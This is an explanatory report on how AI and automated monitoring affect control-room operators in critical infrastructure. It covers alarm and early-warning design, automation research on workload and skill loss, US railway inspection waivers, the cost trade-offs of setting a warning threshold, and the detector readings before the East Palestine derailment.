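# Human operators and AI monitoring in critical infrastructure: warnings, workload, shift work and skill

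## What control-room operators do and what AI monitoring adds

Small crews in control rooms watch electricity grids, pipelines, railways, water works and nuclear plants day and night. They follow the system on screens, correct it when it drifts, and send others out to inspect or repair it. The person on shift is the operator, and the firm that owns the system is the company or, for power and water, the utility. *Digital Twin + AI*, a set of slides from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, compares the control room to a brain that turns data from power stations and lines into decisions. It adds that operators mainly make those decisions for now, because of limits in hardware and software. Laboratories and suppliers are working on those limits, and operators increasingly use programs that monitor the equipment, raise warnings and suggest what to do.

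Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that senses or changes something physical. It includes valve controllers but not billing systems. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the part of OT that collects measurements from distant sites and carries the operator's commands back. The dashboard, or human-machine interface, shows the operator diagrams, trend lines and a list of alarms. An alarm signals a condition that needs a timely response, and it usually goes off when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. An early warning comes from a statistical or learned model that detects a likely fault before any measurement reaches its limit. "Automated warning" here means either an alarm or an early warning.

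### One shift, before and after

The 12-hour shift below is invented, but several of its rules and quantities come from RC West, a branch of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) that oversees grid reliability across much of the western United States. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026) describes some of the RC West operators' duties.

At the morning shift change, the outgoing operator tells the incoming one which lines and generators are out, which limits are tight, which alarms are still active and what work is due. The incoming operator then monitors the grid while a contingency-analysis program repeatedly calculates what would happen if some part of it failed next. Each run at RC West solves more than 10,000 such cases but fails to solve a few. In 2025, the monthly average ranged from about one to about three and a half unsolved cases per five-minute interval. The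 tool gives the operator no answer for those cases.

Mid-morning, the operator's grid-analysis program shows that losing one line would overload another. She first has to find out whether the result is real, because the program works from an estimate of the grid's state that has known flaws. RC West's operators already filter out nuisance voltage results caused by those flaws. If she cannot rule out the overload within 15 minutes, RC West's procedure, revised in early 2026, calls for preliminary countermeasures short of cutting off customers. Thirty minutes after first seeing the result, she declares an insecure operating state.

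Between such events, she is on the telephone. Some planned outages cannot begin until she approves them by voice. She cannot inspect a substation herself, so she calls the utility, whose control room sends a crew. In a power plant or waterworks, a field operator walks a round, reads gauges, listens to pumps and reports by radio what the sensors miss. All of this goes into the log, which she reviews with the next operator at six in the evening.

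When the control room has AI software, one program checks the day's outage requests before she arrives and lists those that look wrong. She finds the right procedure in seconds instead of minutes. Around noon, another program reports that a transformer is warmer than it should be for its load, though far below its alarm limit. She has to decide whether to send someone, record the decision, and tell her relief in the evening that the question is still open. The software has taken over some searching and cross-checking, but it has also added a judgement that nobody used to make, because nobody would have called her about that transformer before.

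Whether the operator is better off depends on her workload and her situation awareness, which people easily confuse. Workload is the demand that tasks place on her time and attention. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures it by having people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. Situation awareness is knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A tool can lower both. For example, an operator who no longer reads the outage requests has more time but knows less about the grid. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, raise this risk in guidance on AI in operational technology that they wrote with seven partner agencies. They warn that staff who rely on the software may oversee less, know less about the state of the plant, and lose the manual skills they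 need when the software fails.

In this report, alert fatigue means that operators respond to warnings more slowly, less often or less thoroughly after many warnings that needed no action. Operator fatigue means tiredness from lost sleep, long hours, time awake or the hour of the night. The agencies' guidance uses "operator fatigue" for the harm that erroneous alarms do, which this report calls alert fatigue. The two need different remedies, because rested operators will still learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong, and a well-tuned detector does not keep tired operators awake at night.

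### Four ways a machine produces a warning

The fixed-limit alarm is the oldest and simplest kind. An engineer sets a limit, and a controller compares each new measurement with it. In a sewage pumping station (an invented example), the limit might be a water level of 3.2 metres in the well. When the water rises above that level, a line appears at the top of the alarm list with the time, place, value and a colour for its priority, and it flashes until the operator acknowledges it. Anyone can check the alarm against the gauge. Its weakness is that the limit doesn't change with the weather, although the same water level has a different significance in a drought than in a storm. Every extra limit also adds alarms to the list, which is why industries have standards for alarm systems.

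An anomaly detector replaces the fixed number with an expectation. Engineers fit a model to records of normal running, so that for given conditions it yields an expected value x̂ and a typical error σ. The detector then computes

z = (x − x̂) / σ

for each new measurement x, and warns when z passes a threshold. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a pump bearing on an oil pipeline has an alarm limit of 95 °C. At today's flow and air temperature the model expects 71 °C, give or take 2 °C. The bearing reads 79 °C. That is 16 degrees short of the alarm but four typical errors above expectation, so a detector with its threshold at 3 gives an early warning. The operator sees a trend line leaving its expected band, perhaps with a score beside it. She does not see a broken pump, and often she cannot tell from the screen whether the pump, the sensor or the model is at fault.

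Grid control rooms have long used a similar method. A state estimator finds the set of flows and voltages that best fits thousands of imperfect measurements, and it identifies the measurements that disagree with the rest. RC West counts these disagreements by voltage level, and its estimator leaves the anomalous readings out of the solution. The likely cause is a fault in an instrument or the grid model, so the warning does more to keep the operator's picture of the system accurate than to protect any one machine.

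The failure forecast covers a longer period. Its model uses sensor history and maintenance records to estimate the chance that a running machine will fail within a given time. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a fictional industrial generator for which the company wants 30 days' notice of failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance cost. Their concern in that example is that good equipment will be replaced too early. The screen shows a recommendation with a date, and a maintenance planner may well be the first to read it. The operator learns of it later, through a request to take the generator out of service. The agencies would still prefer the forecasts to appear on the operator's existing displays, together with a check for outlying predictions.

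CAISO's language-model assistant, developed with the software supplier Open Access Technology International (OATI), handles requests to take lines and generators out for maintenance. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the assistant flags anomalies in a new request, identifies the transmission paths or areas it affects, and recommends next steps based on procedures and similar past events. An operator can ask, for example, which requests might limit Path 66, the California–Oregon connection, the next day. The program searches procedures and past records, passes the relevant extracts to the language model, and returns an answer with references, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Supplying real documents reduces invented answers, but an answer can still misstate what a genuine source says, so the operator still has to open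 the document.

NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the same laboratory under its new name, lists an operator's tasks as monitoring, alarms, contingencies, recalling a similar case, simulation, new operating instructions and control. The list draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of fast expert decisions, in which an experienced person recognises a familiar kind of situation and acts accordingly. An AI assistant that searches for similar past events can offer a similar case to an operator who has never lived through one. This helps junior operators, but they are also the least able to notice when the case does not fit.

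### Where the software sits, and who acts

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to divide an industrial system into levels, from the sensor up to the head office. CISA and ASD's ACSC use its levels to show where AI fits. The table condenses their examples, which include both established and potential uses, so a listed system may not be in use anywhere.

| Level | What is there | Where AI comes in |
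|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies the data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, operator displays | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, data archives | Failure forecasts; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
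| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office work; analysis of exported plant data |

Predictive models typically operate at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. Control-room assistants make this division less clear, because the program may run on a business network while its answers go to someone who can open a breaker.

Whether software may act on its own is a separate question from where it is placed. Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the software advises and a person decides whether to act. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say CAISO's operators keep final authority in this way. Other software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An AI controller that trims solar output to relieve an overloaded local line could run this way. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with this arrangement because trouble can grow before the operator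 notices it. Some automation acts without any human supervision. Protective relays, which disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, worked this way long before AI.

Speed is the main argument for letting software act. Todd Hay of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in a laboratory release that AZoM carried, points to data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, far faster than a person can respond. He is right about the speed, but the argument applies only to decisions that must be made that fast. When a decision can take 15 or 30 minutes, as with the overload in the invented shift, there is time to ask a person. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual work. They also judge that language models almost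 certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

### What was in use or on trial in 2025 and 2026

CAISO's assistant is the best-documented case in a control room, but the evidence is still limited. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that more than 200 staff took part in listening sessions over several months before OATI's engineers adapted the models to CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and procedures. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the assistant has since gone live in production, but Khuhro, who wrote it, is a senior vice president of OATI, the vendor. The article covers a 2026 conference panel at which Gopinathan presented CAISO's results.

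Khuhro reports that RC West receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Analysts spend around 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages. Each night the software analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and another component watches critical outages and alerts staff as conditions change. The eight minutes and the 40 hours are not directly comparable, because people still review the requests and make the decisions. Khuhro does not report how many faulty requests the software missed or how many sound ones it flagged, so its accuracy cannot be judged from this account.

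PNNL is testing its work in its own simulator, the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which replicates a utility's control room. The centre houses EVE@PNNL, a programme for AI analysis and event response. Bruce Walker, a PNNL adviser, says in another release on AZoM that the laboratory wants to bring grid operators there to try new tools without real-world consequences. With Amazon Web Services, it is testing "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, in this case the physics of the grid. The scenarios include power shutoffs during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. PNNL says it aims to reduce the burden on operators, but neither release reports a measurement of it. PNNL's Alex Anderson told the 2026 panel that the physics matters because language models produce data categories that do not exist and sometimes fail to follow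 instructions. His design therefore has software agents call conventional power-flow programs and rerun the contingency analysis on any action they recommend.

Other laboratory projects are further from use in control rooms. *eGridGPT* describes a language model that suggests actions to operators and tests them in a simulated grid, and claims to be the first research of its kind. Argonne National Laboratory tested its GridMind assistant on standard grid models with several commercial language models and found the results consistently correct. This is encouraging for the calculations, which GridMind leaves to established tools, but it is little evidence of how well the assistant would work for a tired operator at night with a stale data feed. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real time.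 *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, mostly discusses how machine-learning advice can help control-room staff.

Routine use of AI is easier to find away from the control desk. NS Energy reports that Netze BW, a German distribution company, already gives its field engineers image recognition that reads equipment labels and identifies insulating material from the colour of a switch. Stadtwerk am See, a smaller German utility, has so far only simulated AI control of a local grid, using data from an industrial estate. The obstacle is that many German distribution companies have few measurements from their low-voltage lines, and a model cannot monitor a line without them.

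Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, finds that utilities use AI to prioritize maintenance and forecast demand, but that uneven or unauditable outputs limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not retrace what an AI system had read and done. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has started developing a shared method for judging whether an AI tool is ready for operational use. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the initiative has more than 25 founding members and that the method will cover levels of autonomy, among other things. EPRI is still studying whether AI can safely work with live operational data and alarms.

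All of these cases come from electricity, and most from the United States, so they don't show how far nuclear plants, pipelines, railways or water works have adopted AI monitoring. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC covers every kind of infrastructure, but it is advice, and its worked example is a hypothetical generator.

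## Deciding which inspection and monitoring tasks to hand over

An inspection round combines several tasks, and a machine can take over some of them far more easily than others. The first step is therefore to list the tasks separately. For each one, the company notes what people learn from it, including what they smell, hear or come across by chance. It then chooses which part to give the machine: collecting information, analysing it, deciding what to do, or acting. Finally, it lists the new work the machine creates for people, which includes answering warnings, checking sensors and updating the model after repairs.

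The table does this for an invented waterworks, where the operator on shift also walks the rounds.

| Task | What people learn from it | What the machine takes | New work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read temperature and vibration on four pumps | Values for the log; signs of a worn bearing | Collecting and analysing | Answer warnings; find drifting sensors |
| Listen and smell in the pump hall | A pump rattling for lack of water, hot insulation, escaping chlorine | Gas detection only | Test the gas detector |
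| Look around on the way | Leaks, a blocked drain, an open door | Nothing | None |
| Compare flow with expected demand | Early sign of a burst main | Collecting and analysing | Tell a burst from unusual demand |
| Start the standby pump when pressure drops | That the first pump has failed | Deciding and acting | Notice the switch and find its cause |

Operators smell, hear and come across things on their rounds that they rarely log as readings, so a trial that compares sensor values with handwritten ones would not reveal the loss of this information. A company can find out what it would lose by asking operators, for a few weeks before the change, to note everything they acted on during a round that the checklist did not cover.

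Shoshana Zuboff described this kind of knowledge in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), her study of computerised workplaces. In pulp and paper mills, managers had moved workers from the plant floor to screens in control rooms. Workers who had judged the pulp by its look, smell and feel now had numbers, which many of them at first distrusted. Zuboff called the old ability action-centred skill and the new one, reasoning about a process from symbols, intellective skill. She described gains as well as losses, since workers who mastered the data could understand more of the process than they had from beside one machine. Her interviews and observations help explain what kind of knowledge people gain on a round, but they don't include a count of the faults people caught by smell or touch.

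### Which part the machine takes

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the four stages in 2000. For a pump, automation at the first stage gathers the bearing temperatures and alerts the operator to unusual ones. At the second, it combines temperature, flow and weather data into a diagnosis, such as a worn bearing. At the third, it selects a response, such as switching to the standby pump, and at the fourth, it makes the switch.

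Each stage also has levels of automation. At the third stage, software may list options for the operator, choose one and proceed unless the operator objects, or decide alone. A company can set the level at each stage more or less independently, so software can make the diagnosis by itself while a person chooses the response. *Designing automation for human use* proposes judging these choices mainly by how they affect human performance.

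Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose matching the kind of human oversight to the task. In predictive maintenance, a person would supervise the software and override it when necessary. Restoring service after a failure would require a person's approval first. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. No trial supports the scheme, and for maintenance it relies on a supervisor noticing when the software is wrong about the equipment's condition.

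### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation is hardest for operators who seldom do it, because manual skill fades without use. Knowledge of the process also fades unless operators use it and see the results. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called by an alarm to a failing process does not have that time, and the process probably needs unusual actions.

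Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that people can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer weighs more variables than an operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

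The argument applies less well to a busy control room. Bainbridge pointed out that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, and an operator who spends the shift on the telephone and approving outages has more to do than watch an unchanging display. The studies of computer assistance that she cited also had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with the computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single process variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Computer assistance seems to be more useful when operators have a lot to do.

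### What the experiments found

Linda Onnasch and colleagues put part of the argument to a statistical test in 2014. Their meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A later stage or a higher level counted as more automation. Because the experiments measured different things in different units, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings. Without ties,

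τ = (C − D) / N

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C the number of pairs in which more automation went with a higher score, and D the number in which it went with a lower one. A value of +1 means the score rose at every step, and −1 that it fell at every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
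| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but made people worse at resuming the task by hand, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. The reduction in workload, a common reason for buying automation, is the least certain result. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and workload rose strongly with automation in two experiments. The loss of situation awareness only just met the threshold (p = 0.049). Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

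The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automating the analysis of information with automating the choice of action, where τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown. The second figure is uncertain because only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that people who still choose the action have to keep thinking about the system. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work matters.

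Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a utility cannot use a τ of −0.34 to estimate how many more minutes a manual recovery would take. In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students who had learned the task for the occasion, so their results do not reflect the slow loss of skill over years, which is half of Bainbridge's case. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They prefer to derive design principles from particular cases. Their objection is sound for the size of the effects, but a company has to decide which tasks to hand over before anyone has studied its plant. The safer assumption is that its operators will also recover less well when software has been choosing for them.

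### Track inspection on American railways

US railways have argued over handing tasks to machines since 2018, when the safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), approved the first test programmes. The debate concerns field inspectors more than desk operators, but its public record is unusually full.

Federal rules require visual inspection of most main lines twice a week, with an inspector walking or riding slowly along the track. Automated inspection uses lasers, cameras and other sensors mounted on a special car or an ordinary freight train. According to the FreightWaves opinion column *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, the equipment measures the distance between the rails, their alignment and other geometry under the weight of a loaded train, and can detect deviations too small for the eye to see.

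The inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, agrees that automated inspection cars find more defects than visual inspection does. But according to *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, the union told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) in 2021 that inspectors cover a broader range of conditions, including drainage, vegetation, the roadbed, switches and the bars that join rails. The FRA sided with the union in March 2022 and refused to let the freight railway BNSF extend automated inspection to more lines. A federal court later ordered the FRA to allow the expansion.

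The two sides' best-known figures do not contradict each other. The Association of American Railroads, the railways' trade group, says automated inspection has in some cases reduced track geometry defects by 90%. The union claims that the machines can detect only 26% of all track-related defects, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The first figure is a reduction in the defects that the machines measure, while the second is the share of all track-related defects that they can detect. Both figures come from interested parties. It is also unclear whether the union is counting types of defect or individual defects, which could give very different percentages.

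Visual inspection is also an imperfect benchmark, because inspectors can miss defects. In 2021 a passenger train derailed at Joplin, Montana, killing three people. Investigators blamed the accident partly on worn rail and other track defects, which they thought the BNSF inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. The railways say that fewer routine inspections would let them send inspectors to riskier places. That would address the workload problem at Joplin only if the railways did not also enlarge each inspector's territory.

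In April 2025 the association asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month and add a monthly run by a geometry-measuring system. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the railways' claim that safety improved in extended tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern, even with visual inspections only twice a month. BNSF separately claimed "substantial improvements" in defect rates compared with the period before its own waiver (Federal Register, 2025). Such a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of extra machine runs from that of fewer visual inspections, because both changed together.

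The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) was more cautious about the tests. It found potential safety benefits from the machines, but several railways had never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum. An advisory group met 11 times to review the results and disbanded without agreement. On 5 December 2025 the agency allowed visual inspections to be reduced to one a week for five years, and said it would consider further cuts after the first year's results.

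If defects start at random times and the next inspection always finds them, a defect goes undetected on average for half the interval between inspections. That is under two days at two inspections a week, three and a half days at one, and about a week at two a month. If the machine runs only once a month, a geometry defect goes undetected for about 15 days on average, unless an inspector sees it first. This is a good reason to take up the union's other proposal, to run the machines more often and keep the visual inspections as they are.

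The waiver's conditions also show how much work a machine creates for people:

- A qualified person must review and validate all the measurements. Every deviation counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it erroneous.
- Someone must verify every defect in the field. The railway must protect traffic from it within 24 hours of notification, or immediately if the defect is severe enough to lower the track's permitted speed by two classes or more.
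- The railway must train its inspectors and supervisors, calculate defect rates after each run, report monthly on each group of lines, and notify the regulator within 24 hours of any derailment.

Notification occurs when the reviewer validates the data, so the 24 hours do not start while measurements wait for review. The agency requires prompt review but sets no time limit. A company that copies this arrangement should set one and assign enough reviewers to meet it.

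A railway loses the relief for a group of lines if the machines find more than 2.0 geometry defects, or more than 0.1 severe ones, per 100 miles tested. A single severe defect therefore returns any group with less than 1,000 tested miles to twice-weekly inspection until the rate recovers. The safeguard is strict, but it covers only geometry. A cracked joint bar or a blocked drain would not change either rate, and the monthly runs need not include crossovers or the diverging routes at switches. To assess any harm from the missing visits, the agency will have to look at derailments and at the defects that inspectors still report.

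CSX, another large freight railway, planned to start on 1 July 2026 on more than 3,000 route miles. According to the union, Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August for its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania. Two of the four derailments just west of the city that year happened after that, on 11 August and 23 October. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and used the machines only as a supplement, so the derailments and its results there are not evidence for or against fewer inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration warned railways that data from a line where inspections have not been reduced cannot show that reducing them is safe.

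### Counting the minutes in one shift

A plant manager can estimate the effect on workload before buying anything. In the invented waterworks, the operator walks three 40-minute rounds in a 12-hour shift, for a total of 120 minutes. The company installs sensors and an early-warning model and cuts the rounds to one. Each warning takes six minutes to check and record, and logging takes another ten minutes per shift.

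| | Rounds | Warnings | Logging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 × 40 = 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 minutes |
| After, 14 warnings | 40 | 14 × 6 = 84 | 10 | 134 minutes |
| After, 5 warnings | 40 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 10 | 80 minutes |

The same software can save 40 minutes a shift or add 14, depending on how many warnings it gives. With n warnings, the new total is 50 + 6n minutes, so the software saves time at up to 11 warnings a shift and adds time at 12 or more. The warning threshold largely determines that number, so a company should ask the supplier for the expected number of warnings per shift as well as the model's accuracy.

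The six-minute figure may be too low, because it assumes that the operator can resolve a warning from her desk. If one warning in five sends her across the site for an extra 25 minutes, the total with five warnings rises from 80 to 105 minutes. The total also doesn't account for timing. She can postpone a round when the telephone rings, but three warnings may arrive during the same call.

The calculation also leaves out what operators used to find on the abandoned rounds. With three evenly spaced rounds, someone passes through the pump hall every four hours. With one round, someone passes through only every twelve. A leak that no sensor covers would then run for an average of six hours instead of two before anyone saw it. The company could use the time saved for a second round. At five warnings a shift, the total would be 120 minutes, as before, and someone would visit the hall every six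 hours.

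## Setting the threshold for an early warning

The waterworks software saved time only if it gave few enough warnings. The number of warnings depends mostly on the threshold, the score at which the company has the software alert the operator. The scores of healthy and faulty machines overlap, because a healthy pump can run warm on a hot afternoon and a failing one can look normal while the fault is still small. A lower threshold therefore catches more faults but also sends the operator to more healthy machines.

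Each time the model scores a machine, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fault developing | Hit | Miss |
| No fault | False alarm | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty machines that produce a warning. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy machines that do. Suppliers usually quote these two figures, but an operator looking at a warning needs to know how likely it is to be true. That is its precision, which also depends on the base rate, the share of machines that have a fault in the first place. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

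precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The top line counts the hits, and the bottom line counts all the warnings.

### A thousand pumps

Suppose a model scores 1,000 pumps once a day, and 1 in 2,000 has a developing fault. With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the model produces an average of 0.45 true warnings and about 10 false alarms a day. Only 4.3% of the warnings are true, so the operator finds a real fault about once in 23 checks.

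The 1% false positive rate can produce many false warnings because it applies to almost all the pumps. If the supplier tests the same model on pumps half of which are faulty, 99% of the warnings will be true. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise companies to compare false positives with the base rate.

The next table shows what happens when the company raises the threshold. It assumes that the scores of healthy and faulty pumps follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for faulty pumps centred 3.6 typical errors above the curve for healthy ones. It also assumes that each fault is detectable on only one day, which makes about 183 faults a year.

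| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical errors above expectation | 2.33 | 2.75 | 3.09 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80.5% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Warnings per day | 10.4 | 3.4 | 1.35 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 12% | 26% |
| Missed faults per year | 18 | 36 | 55 |
| Daily checking time, at 15 minutes each | 157 min | 51 min | 20 min |

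Moving from the low threshold to the high one frees more than two hours a day, but about 37 more faults are missed each year. Even at the high threshold, three warnings in four are false. For half the warnings to be true at 90% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045%, close to the base rate. No threshold on this model can achieve that, so the company would need a better model or better sensors.

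The sensitivity figure is also less certain than it looks, because faults are rare. If the supplier's 90% rests on 18 faults caught out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At the low threshold, the system could therefore miss from 2 to 58 faults a year. The company can measure the false-positive rate much more precisely, because it has data from thousands of healthy pump-days.

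### Putting a price on each error

The software should warn when the expected cost of silence is higher than the expected cost of a needless check. Let p be the probability that this particular pump is faulty, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra loss when a fault develops without a warning. The condition is then

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Suppose 15 minutes of the operator's time costs $20 and a missed fault costs $2,000. The software should then warn about any pump with more than about a 1% chance of being faulty. Over a year, misses and false alarms together cost about $109,000 at the low threshold, $93,000 at the middle one and $117,000 at the high one. The middle threshold is the cheapest whenever a miss costs roughly 40 to 150 times as much as a false alarm, so the company can choose it without knowing either cost exactly.

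Average precision is a poor guide to this choice. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds seven warnings a day. Overall, 1 in 23 warnings is true, but only about 1 in 150 of the extra ones is. The company should ask whether the extra warnings are worth having.

Different pumps can also have different thresholds. If a standby pump can take over and a miss costs $500, the software should warn only when the chance of a fault reaches about 4%. For the only pump supplying a hospital, where a miss might cost $50,000, it should warn at 0.04%. The formula requires scores that are accurate probabilities, so that about 5% of the pumps with a score of 5% turn out to be faulty. Many detectors produce scores that aren't probabilities, and someone has to compare them with past faults before applying the formula.

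Operator time is hard to price at a flat $20 per check. An operator who can spare only an hour a day cannot do 157 minutes of checks, however much a miss would cost. The company then has to raise the threshold or give the checks to someone else. A price per check also leaves out the effect of frequent false alarms on how people respond to true ones.

### When the plant or the model drifts

The error rates measured before launch hold only while new data from the plant resembles the model's training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC call the later loss of accuracy "model drift" and warn that changes to a production process can cause it. They give no measured rates, but the pump example shows how sensitive a threshold can be.

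Suppose the typical error is 2 °C, the company uses the low threshold, and a new lubricant makes every bearing run 1 °C warmer than the model predicts. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4%, and the operator now gets about 34 warnings a day. Checking them all would take more than eight hours, so she will notice the increase on the first day.

If the bearings instead read 1 °C cooler, perhaps because of replacement sensors, false alarms fall from ten a day to about two, but sensitivity also falls to 78% and missed faults rise from 18 to 40 a year. Operators would probably welcome having fewer alarms. To discover the problem, someone has to check whether the model gave a warning before maintenance crews found each fault. With so few faults, it could take months to tell a real decline from bad luck.

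Retraining the model on recent data can restore the error rates, but it can also teach the model that a slowly worsening pump is normal, so engineers need to keep data from suspect machines out of the new training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want companies to set performance limits in advance and return the plant to its non-AI systems if the model fails to meet them. For the pumps, the limit could be a maximum number of warnings per day or missed faults per quarter.

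### Lead time against certainty

A fault usually becomes easier to recognise as it grows, so a company can be more certain of it by waiting. Suppose a developing fault warms a bearing by 1 °C a day and the bearing fails on day 20. With a typical error of 2 °C, the reading crosses the low threshold after 4.7 days on average and the high one after 6.2 days. The high threshold cuts false alarms to a tenth but shortens the warning by a day and a half. That is worthwhile if a replacement bearing arrives within a week. If it takes 14 days, the low threshold leaves enough time, at 15.3 days, but the high one does not, at 13.8.

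The company can also wait until the model has flagged a pump on two consecutive days. If the errors on the two days were independent, the low threshold's false-positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.01% and its sensitivity from 90% to 81%. Precision would rise to about 80%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a faulty sensor that causes a false alarm today will probably cause another tomorrow.

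A company should first find out how long the operator needs to check the warning and how long the crew needs to act on it, then choose the strictest threshold that leaves that much time. There may be days to spare with a slowly wearing pump, but much less time with an overheating wheel bearing on a moving train.

### The East Palestine derailment

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed at East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, several of them carrying hazardous chemicals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined readings from the last three trackside detectors the bearing passed. These detectors compare the temperature of each passing bearing with that of the air. A healthy bearing is 20 to 25 degrees hotter than the air, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation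 Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024).

| Detector | Bearing temperature above the air | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
| Salem, about 11 miles later | 103°F | Low-priority alert to the railway's monitoring desk |
| East Palestine, 19 miles later | 253°F | Radio alarm to the crew |

Norfolk Southern's rules told crews to stop and inspect a train when a bearing reached 170°F above the air temperature, or when the two bearings on one axle differed by at least 115°F. Above 200°F, the crew had to remove the car from the train. The Salem reading did not reach the limit for stopping, so the crew received no alarm. The desk received its alert, but nobody there contacted the crew before the train reached the next detector. A train at 50 mph takes about 23 minutes to cover 19 miles, so there was time for a radio call.

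The Federal Railroad Administration found that the engineer was already slowing the train when the alarm reached the cab, because he expected a red signal. By then the bearing was 253°F above the air temperature and the alarm was certainly correct, but it came too late to prevent the derailment.

The bearing's temperature trend was an earlier sign of trouble than the 170°F limit. Between Sebring and Salem, the bearing warmed by 65°F in about 11 miles. At that rate it would reach the limit roughly 11 miles past Salem, well before the next detector. A rule that projected each reading forward to the next detector would have flagged the train at Salem. That is clear in hindsight, but one derailment cannot show how many trains without faults the rule would stop. Fortune (2024) reported that heat from a burning bearing takes time to reach the outside of the axle, where the detector measures it,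 so the readings may also lag behind the fault.

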